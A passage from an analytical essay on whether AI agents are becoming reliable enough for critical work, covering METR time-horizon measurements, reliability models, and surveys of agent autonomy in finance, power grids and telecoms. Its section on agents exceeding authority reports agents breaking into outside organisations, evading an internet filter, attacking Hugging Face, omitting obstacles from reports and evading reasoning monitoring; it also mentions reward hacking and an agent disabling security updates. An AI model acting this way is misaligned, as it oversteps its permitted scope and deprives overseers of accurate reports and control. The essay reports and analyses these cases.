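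Their own example suggests a bigger effect. With GPT-5, OpenAI automated the choice of when to think at length, and they report that use of the thinking models then rose dramatically. A supplier of banking software could likewise turn on an agent that drafts loan decisions, and the drafts would appear in thousands of banks within a week. The supplier would have much more trouble getting those banks to accept the drafts without review, because each bank is responsible for its own lending. The British survey fits this pattern, since most firms had agents but very few had given them broad autonomy.

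The slow-diffusion view is also less informative about the organisations that matter most in *AI 2027*. An AI company can use its own agents the day it builds them, without waiting for a supplier or a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that even self-improving AI would meet outside obstacles, such as the time needed to run experiments on people or change institutions. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis, so it doesn't rule out the military handover in *AI 2027*.

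*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum discussion, reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but "out of the box" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether this has happened.

Some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. Jones adds that weak links may bring the risks forward, because damage to one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can hurt the rest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance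 that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

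## Whether agents become reliable enough for critical work

The four views differ on whether agents will become reliable enough for critical work, whether organisations will then give them authority over it, and how much authority would be dangerous. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect agents to become reliable within a few years and organisations to hand over authority quickly afterwards. GATE models only what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept an early date for reliable agents and still expect organisations to take decades to give them authority. Reliability is the easiest of the three to measure, and the best-known measurements are METR's time horizons.

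### How METR measures time horizons

To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For some tasks, it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates.

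METR then runs an agent six times on each task. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a pass without properly doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which it is 80%.

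A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Assessing 1,000 loan applications counts as one short task done 1,000 times, not as a long task. METR's professionals are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. An employee who knows the system could often do the same work much faster.

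### The latest measurements

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, reports that only 19 of the software tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours.

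Estimates of how fast horizons grow depend on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days since 2024.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That report also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

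The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift a forecast by about 1.2 doublings, or five months if horizons double every four months.

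Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent growth more impressive, because the newest models made their gains on the longer tasks.

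### From 50% to 99% reliability

A bank couldn't let an agent lend unsupervised if it got half the applications wrong. Even with a 99% success rate, an agent that handled 1,000 applications a day would get ten of them wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon (the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time), because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

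A simple model can give a rough estimate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour one. For any success rate p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

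For 99% reliability, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.0145, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. To complete an eight-hour task 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 552 hours, which is 34 times the current 16 hours, or 5.1 doublings.

| Success rate | Longest task with a 16-hour horizon | Doublings needed for an eight-hour task | Months if horizons double every 4 months | Months if horizons double every 7 months |
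|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.7 | 7 | 12 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 8.4 | 34 | 59 |

Counting from May 2026, agents would complete eight-hour tasks with 99% success between January 2028 and May 2029. The November figures give a similar result. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, agents would reach it in January 2028, after 3.8 more doublings at 3.6 months each. These dates assume that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects this because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate.

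The dates are probably too early, though. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. Ord has since changed his mind about the model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a Weibull curve:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, so they do worse on short tasks than the original model predicts and better on very long ones. Their 99% horizon is therefore shorter than that model predicts.

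If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, its two published horizons determine both METR's curve (with β at 0.84) and the Weibull curve (with k at 0.69). Each curve gives a different date for completing eight-hour tasks with 99% success:

| Curve | 99% horizon now | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 14 minutes | 5.1 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
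| METR's curve | 4 minutes | 6.8 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Weibull curve | 2 minutes | 7.8 | December 2028 | December 2030 |

The gap between the last two curves can be much wider. In the fits Ord discusses, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. The available data can't show which is right, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

People wouldn't pass this test either, since Ord notes that METR's professionals succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks. But at banks and power companies, colleagues, checks and procedures catch many human mistakes. An agent that works much faster than a person could make mistakes too quickly for these safeguards to catch.

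### Whether failures repeat

An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed half the time on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. A bank could use the second kind of agent safely if it could identify the tasks the agent gets right.

Real agents fall between the two. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, but only four reliably.

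*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So if a bank uses a second copy of its loan agent to check the first, the second copy may well make the same mistake.

Zhao also disputes the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall over time, even if the risk stays constant or rises during each task. For example, if an agent fails early on all the hard tasks, only the easy ones are left in the later data.

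Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. In Zhao's model, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, where k here describes how the risk of failure changes during a single task. The longer task is twice as long if the risk is constant and less than twice as long if it rises. Zhao found signs of a rising risk for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Another explanation is that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

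*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also concludes that the risk of failure rises as tasks get longer. It projects a success rate of 42% for eight-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks. If this is right, companies could reduce failures by keeping runs short and checking the work between them, though they would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

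### Evidence from real work

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, but most office work has neither. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how reliably an agent could run a power grid.

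The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check each answer, but a bank may not find out for years whether a loan was a good decision.

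The most direct evidence on real work comes from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. The writer Ramez Naam uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

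Under Ord's original model, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks would succeed on 99% of tasks that take about 43 seconds. The task length at 99% would have to double 9.4 times to reach eight hours, which would happen around the end of 2029 if each doubling took four months, or in spring 2032 if each took seven.

Naam's figures have weaknesses too. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and the size of that adjustment is uncertain. Staff also choose which tasks to give an agent, so if they give a better model harder 15-minute tasks, its success rate could stay flat even though it is more capable. METR measures a task's length by how long its professionals take, and Naam says an expert might do a benchmark task up to ten times faster. That would explain a large part of the gap, though not all of it.

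AI can also speed up research before it is reliable enough to work alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but staff told METR that AI still mainly assisted with research rather than doing it fully autonomously.

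This gives some support to the feedback loop in *AI 2027*, and if the loop continues, the doubling time could be shorter than four months. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Some researchers test agents by having them run businesses or organise events. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers that handle staff, suppliers and paperwork. These experiments include the interruptions and unclear instructions that benchmarks leave out, but there are too few to tell whether agents succeed 99% of the time.

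### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can complete its task and still do something its operator never allowed. A loan-processing agent told to reduce missing paperwork might log in to an applicant's email account and fetch the documents itself. The agent would pass a test that checks only for complete files.

Several agents went beyond their authorised scope in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

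Anthropic said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that month, after a large group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It announced a broader pause for its most capable models after the September incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

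These incidents show that more capable agents don't necessarily respect limits more reliably. They don't show how often agents exceed their authority, because the companies haven't published the total number of comparable runs. Some happened in security tests, where developers had asked agents to attack computer systems. A bank's agent would have a different job and should have fewer hacking tools.

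OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Such omissions are a serious problem for human-on-the-loop supervision, since a loan officer who relies on an agent's reports can't correct a problem the agent leaves out. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz adds that the model often does more than users want, though this is his impression from his own use and other people's reactions, not a measured rate.

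### Measurements that would settle the question

METR's six runs per task are enough to estimate an agent's average success rate across many tasks, but not to show that it is reliable on any one of them. An agent with a true success rate of 61% on a task would pass all six runs about 5% of the time. To be 95% sure that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure.

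Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths. A bank could give an agent loan files with 5, 20 and 80 documents and have it process each one hundreds of times. The results would show whether the risk of failure rises as the agent works, which comparisons between unrelated tasks can't show.

The tasks would also need to come from real work and stay the same for every model, so that changes in what staff delegate don't distort the trend. Experienced employees should do the same tasks, with their usual checks. Testers should count unauthorised actions and misleading reports separately from ordinary failures, because an agent that stops and asks for help does much less damage than one that hides a mistake.

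If the 99% horizon on such tasks doubled every four months, and unauthorised actions became rarer at the same pace, agents could be reliable enough for much critical work by around 2030. If only the 50% and 80% horizons kept growing, agents would become better assistants, but people would still have to check their work.

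## How much decision-making companies and banks have handed over

Tests of reliability can't show how much authority organisations have given to agents, because a bank can let an error-prone agent lend on its own or keep a loan officer checking one that hasn't made a mistake in a year. Surveys of companies could show it, but most record only whether a company uses agents.

### What company surveys measure

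*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's yearly survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%. The sample leans towards large companies. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which few companies reach.

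McKinsey defined agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Respondents said how far their company had got with agents in each function, from no use through experiments and pilots to scaling. McKinsey didn't ask in this question whether anyone approves the agents' actions, so a bank where an officer signs off every loan and a bank where nobody does could both answer "scaling".

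Even companies that are scaling agents seem to use them in only part of the business. Across companies of all sizes, about 29% of respondents reported scaling agents somewhere, but only 12% reported doing so in IT, the most common function, and 3% in manufacturing, the least common. The shares for all eleven functions add up to 84%, or an average of about three functions for each company that is scaling agents.

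Only 37% of respondents said that AI had added anything to their company's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. Companies may still delegate many decisions to agents, because each decision might be worth almost nothing. The low share also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electrification, in which factories gained little until they reorganised. Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

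In most functions, companies in this group are scaling agents at over three times the rate of the rest. They are also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. A company can therefore use agents heavily and also have stricter rules about human approval.

The survey is also a reason to doubt forecasts based on companies' own expectations. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. If banks overestimated delegation to the same degree, about a third would have autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, rather than the 76% that expect them. But the two errors may differ in size, and banks have five years, rather than one, to meet their expectations.

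The US Census Bureau's business survey found lower AI use, at 18% of American firms in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discusses this rise in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach about 37% by the end of 2028. Like other counts of firms that use AI, the survey doesn't measure how much decision-making they have handed over to it.

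Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing how much authority AI has, but it covers only the company's own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so it may not count as delegation. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and staff told METR's investigators that AI still mainly assisted with research. Even if the true figure is half as high, AI's role at Anthropic has grown much faster than the use of agents at large companies. That fits the expectation in *AI 2027* that AI developers will delegate first.

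### Where an agent could decide in finance

Banks and insurers make large numbers of similar decisions and keep records of them, so delegation should be easier to measure in finance than in most sectors. An agent could take over at least six kinds of decision:

| Area | What an agent could decide | How easily the firm could undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whether to lend, how much and at what rate | Hard once the borrower has spent the money |
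| Payments | Whether, when and to whom to send money | Hard once the recipient has moved it on |
| Fraud | Whether to block a card or freeze an account | Easy, though the customer may have missed a bill |
| Treasury | Where to keep the firm's own cash and when to move it | Usually possible, but at a cost |
| Claims | Whether to pay an insurance claim, and how much | Easier after a wrong refusal than a wrong payout |
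| Investment | What to buy or sell, and when | Only at the new market price |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes AI systems by whether they can take economic action. A system that can pay for data, route an order or sign a transaction meets that test, however simple its software, while an assistant that explains a risk report does not. A mistaken trading signal moves no money until someone acts on it, but a payment instruction changes who owns what. Algorithmic trading, in which a program turns market signals into orders, is an older kind of automation that works within fixed rules and limits.

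Gong also points out that delegation can pass down a chain. A bank might give a task to an agent that relies on another company's model, buys data from a second supplier and asks another agent to make the payment. The bank then has to check that every step stayed within the authority it granted, not only that it authorised the first agent.

Speed is the main commercial reason to accept these risks. In PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the software company Taktile, imagines a small business getting an answer on a loan in five minutes instead of 14 days. He has an interest in banks believing this, but if a rival answered in five minutes, a bank whose officers took a day to approve each loan would start to lose customers.

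### What British firms let agents do

The Bank of England and the FCA ask firms how much autonomy their AI has, which makes their survey the most useful evidence on delegation in finance. In the 2024 edition, 118 firms described their uses of AI, and 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making. The Bank of England classed 24% of that group as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions itself but was designed to have people oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Semi-autonomous uses therefore made up about 13% of all uses, compared with 2% for fully autonomous decisions. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance to the business and only 16% as high.

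In 2026 the regulators asked specifically about agents. According to DIGIT, 196 firms took part, and the 105 that completed the full survey reported four levels of autonomy:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
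| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

A firm can appear in more than one row. The last row probably represents two firms, which is too few to support a trend, because one more firm would raise the figure by half.

Firms give agents more freedom where mistakes do less harm. DIGIT reports that productivity and coding agents are the most common types, and that 16% of firms use agents to automate communication with customers, while 34% either do so or plan to within the next year. No more than 9% of firms, at most nine, use agents to execute trades, and the same is true of approving customer outcomes and initiating payments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own.

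The same article gives one reason for this caution. Researchers at the Wharton business school simulated AI programs trading with one another and found that the programs could gradually arrive at manipulated prices without communicating, by responding to each other's trades. Someone checking only one firm's trades might see nothing wrong.

Firms' own risk departments also slow the handover. At the roundtables in late 2025, participants told the Bank of England that these departments were cautious partly because they lacked people with AI skills and partly because they wanted to be able to prove they were meeting regulators' expectations. Participants also said that banks' traditional way of checking a model, by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs, no longer worked well for the most complex models. Systems from outside suppliers add to the problem, since ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports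 that only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from other companies.

If firms stopped approving each action an AI agent takes, they would need good monitoring, which many don't have yet. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. If a bank without ongoing monitoring let its loan agent work alone, no officer would approve the agent's actions and, in practice, nobody would be supervising it.

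A count of firms also hides differences in size. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those highly important to the business. One of these firms deciding to trust its agents could matter more than a dozen small lenders doing the same.

### Surveys that find more autonomy

Other surveys seem to contradict the British figure of 2%. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an international non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. That means about 58% of all the firms had agents with some autonomy.

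Most of this gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". If the word covers any agent that can act, the comparable British figure includes firms whose agents follow predefined rules or have conditional autonomy. That share is between 46% and 70%, depending on how many firms appear in more than one of the three rows. The Cloud Security Alliance's 58% is within that range, so the two surveys may describe a similar situation.

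Agent use is lower in Hong Kong, but the mixture appears similar. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports on a Securities and Futures Commission survey of 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed companies in the city, conducted in July and August 2026. The survey found that 30% used agents and another 25% were running pilots, with varying degrees of autonomy and human involvement. Some of the agents helped with trading-related activities, and 90% of firms had connected AI tools to their internal systems, which an agent needs before it can do anything without a person's help.

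Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Gartner predicted in December 2025 that 40% of financial services firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. The British and Cloud Security Alliance survey figures are well above that level, and the Hong Kong figure is below it unless pilots count. None of the surveys represents financial firms worldwide, but Gartner's forecast doesn't look too high. The forecast covers only the use of agents, so its accuracy would be little evidence that Gartner is also right about decisions.

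### Payments made by agents

Britain still seems to be at the pilot stage with agents that make payments. Legal 500 reports that applications to the FCA's AI Lab and testing environment rose by about 50% in a year and included several pilots of such payments. According to The Paypers, the FCA has said that agents can already manage payments and investments and transact with other agents. So agents can already do more than most British firms expect to allow over the next year.

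Gong expects the earliest experiments to happen in decentralised finance, where people trade and lend through programs on a blockchain without a bank. A software agent can use a digital wallet there almost as a person would. An agent's owner would have to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and agree who is liable for mistakes before the agent could deal with a bank. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase already documents a way for agents to pay for data and online services in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency. Early growth could therefore show up in small payments between programs, while ordinary bank transfers hardly change.

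A total for agent-made payments would depend heavily on which payments count as agent-made. Suppose a bank's customers make 1,000 payments in a day. People approve 380 of them, standing instructions trigger 600 on fixed dates, and agents choose the recipient and the amount for the other 20. Software started 62% of the payments, including the 2% that agents decided. Two projections for 2030 could therefore differ 31-fold just because one included standing instructions. Including payments that an agent prepares and a customer then confirms would give a third total.

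Gartner's $15 trillion forecast for purchases between businesses doesn't measure how much decision-making companies will have handed over, because a person could still approve every payment in it. To compare today's payments with a 2030 total, forecasters would need to count only payments that went through without a person individually approving them, and report both their number and value.

### What financial authorities expect

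Financial authorities expect delegation to grow but are less willing than analyst firms to put a number on it. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, examines how AI could change retail finance by 2030. It describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and expects consumers to get their own agents soon. It also says that "we don't know how far this goes".

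The review's main concern is an expected shift in risk towards harm across the whole financial system as firms and consumers delegate more decisions to AI. By contrast, if an officer at one bank misjudges a loan, the damage mostly stays at that bank. Among the firms that DIGIT describes, 57% rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber attacks as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly finds that recent advances in AI have increased risks to financial stability through cyber attacks and operational failures.

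In a speech reported by Legal 500, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, called the use of AI agents a "new age of delegation" but argued that finance has always depended on people who act for others and may not share their interests. He called for good governance and accountability instead of new regulations. The comparison is useful because banks have long experience of limiting what traders may do. But unlike a trader, an agent can be copied, so a fault in a widely used one could appear in every bank that runs it.

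The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have so far contributed to work on current adoption, as partners in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* from CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The report draws on 628 financial institutions, AI suppliers and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, and describes an industry "in mid-transition" with a significant gap in execution. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of other findings, reports the view from a global survey that "traditional manual oversight" is a poor fit for AI in finance.

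Some regulators are already preparing for that conclusion. HK01 reports that Hong Kong's commission wants controls in proportion to what an AI system may do and the harm it could cause, rather than mandatory human approval of every output or action. The Paypers reports that the FCA plans to work with firms and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. Neither policy forces banks to delegate, but if more regulators take this approach, a bank that wants its agent to make loans without human approval will face one less obstacle, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for decades of delay will depend more on banks' own caution.

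### Whether agents are on course to make 15% of decisions

Gartner's prediction that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 started from 0% in 2024. If the share rose by the same number of percentage points each year, it would be 7.5% at the end of 2026. Technologies often spread slowly at first, though. If the share began at 0.5%, which is about the most that "0%" could mean after rounding, and grew by a constant factor, it would be:

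share after t years = 0.5% × 30^(t ÷ 4)

That gives about 2.7% at the end of 2026 and 6.4% a year later. If the actual share is between 2.7% and 7.5%, it will therefore be hard to say whether it is ahead of or behind the forecast.

The British survey can't show whether finance is in that range, because it doesn't record what share of its decisions each firm delegates. The gap matters a great deal. Suppose that all 105 firms make the same number of decisions, and that any firm reporting one level of autonomy also reports the levels below it. The share of decisions that agents make without approval then depends on three guesses:

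| Highest level of autonomy at the firm | Firms | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad autonomy | 2 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Conditional autonomy | 21 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 25 | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Decision support only, or no agents | 57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All firms** | **105** | **1%** | **4%** | **11%** |

The same answers could come from a sector that is behind Gartner's prediction, roughly on course or well ahead of it. The real firms also differ in size. If decisions are as concentrated among firms as AI systems are, the ten largest firms each make about 4% of them on average. One such firm could raise the sector's share of decisions made by agents by two percentage points by letting agents make half of its own.

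Counting decisions directly would avoid these guesses, and banks could do it from their own records. For each loan, the bank would log the loan's value, who or what made the decision, and whether a person approved it before it took effect. It would also log how long the approval took, because 1,000 approvals at 29 seconds each are weak evidence of human judgement. Regulators could then compare banks by the number and value of the loan decisions they delegate, and distinguish a bank that delegates only its £500 loans from one that delegates its mortgages.

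The Bank of England describes its AI surveys as biennial, so the next one should come in 2028, in time to test the prediction. Most usefully, the regulators could ask the same firms what share of their lending, claims and payment decisions took effect without approval. Firms would also need to say how many of those decisions older software already made in 2024. Otherwise a fraud filter that has blocked cards automatically for ten years would count as evidence that firms were handing decisions to agents.

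## Delegation in power, water and telecoms networks

Power, water and telecoms companies have let equipment act without human approval for much longer than banks have. When lightning hits a power line, a protection relay (a device that monitors current and voltage) detects the fault and triggers a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line within about a tenth of a second. At a waterworks, a controller starts a pump when the water in a tank falls below a set level. When a telecoms cable breaks, routers send traffic another way. If every decision a machine makes alone counted as delegation, these companies would have delegated most of their routine control decades ago.

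But this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent starts from a goal and works out the steps. If a grid company asked an agent to keep a region supplied through a storm at the lowest cost, the agent might read the weather forecast, order a gas-fired power station to start and call off repairs to a line, even though no engineer had written a rule for that combination. This freedom makes an agent useful in situations that nobody planned for, but also harder to test. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

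### Balancing a power grid

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match almost exactly at every moment. If a large power station fails, the grid's frequency, normally 50 or 60 cycles a second, starts to fall. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to protect themselves and the blackout spreads. Grid companies prevent this with decisions on very different timescales:

| Time available | Typical decision | Who or what usually decides | What an agent could do |
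|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnect a faulty line or draw power from a battery | Relays and controllers with fixed settings | Choose the settings in advance |
| Minutes | Turn power stations up or down | Dispatch software and control-room engineers | Issue the instructions itself |
| Days | Choose which power stations to have ready and which lines to repair | Planners, with help from software | Write the plan and carry it out |

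Agents that run on large language models are too slow to make millisecond decisions themselves, as are people. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends full automation for balancing at this speed, within safety limits and with fallback mechanisms, and human-on-the-loop supervision for steady operation. The paper also recommends that a person approve each high-consequence step when a company restores service after a failure, and that people set the goals and limits in a crisis.

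Speed is a good reason to leave people out of the fastest decisions, but it doesn't apply to daily planning, because a planner has hours to read an agent's plan for tomorrow. Decisions that must be made within minutes are harder to classify. If dispatch software issues new instructions every five minutes, an engineer would have to approve 288 sets a day, so a grid company might delegate these decisions before it delegates the daily plan.

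They would also be easier to test. The loan bank's test of 300,000 decisions without a ruinous mistake would take almost three years at 288 decisions a day, but over 800 years at one plan a day.

### The telecoms industry's six levels

TM Forum, an industry association with over 800 members, rates how far a telecoms network runs itself on a scale from 0 to 5. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* gives the level that operators reported in 2025 and the level they expected to reach in 2028:

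| Level | What the system does | Operators in 2025 | Expected in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helps with monitoring, while people carry out all changing tasks | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | Carries out a specific, repetitive subtask | 31% | 6% |
| 2 | Runs certain units under fixed rules | 35% | 31% |
| 3 | Adjusts parts of the network as conditions change | 22% | 39% |
| 4 | Predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network | 6% | 22% |
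| 5 | Runs every service and every part of the network | 0% | 4% |

Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) lists the five things that TM Forum scores: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. At Level 4 the system does the first four, while people still help set the goal. At Level 5 it sets its own goals. A TM Forum benchmark report on Nokia's website describes the step from Level 3 to Level 4 as a shift from machines assisting human decision-makers to machines making the decisions. Level 4 therefore counts as delegation. Software at Level 2 also acts alone, but it follows fixed rules, as a relay does.

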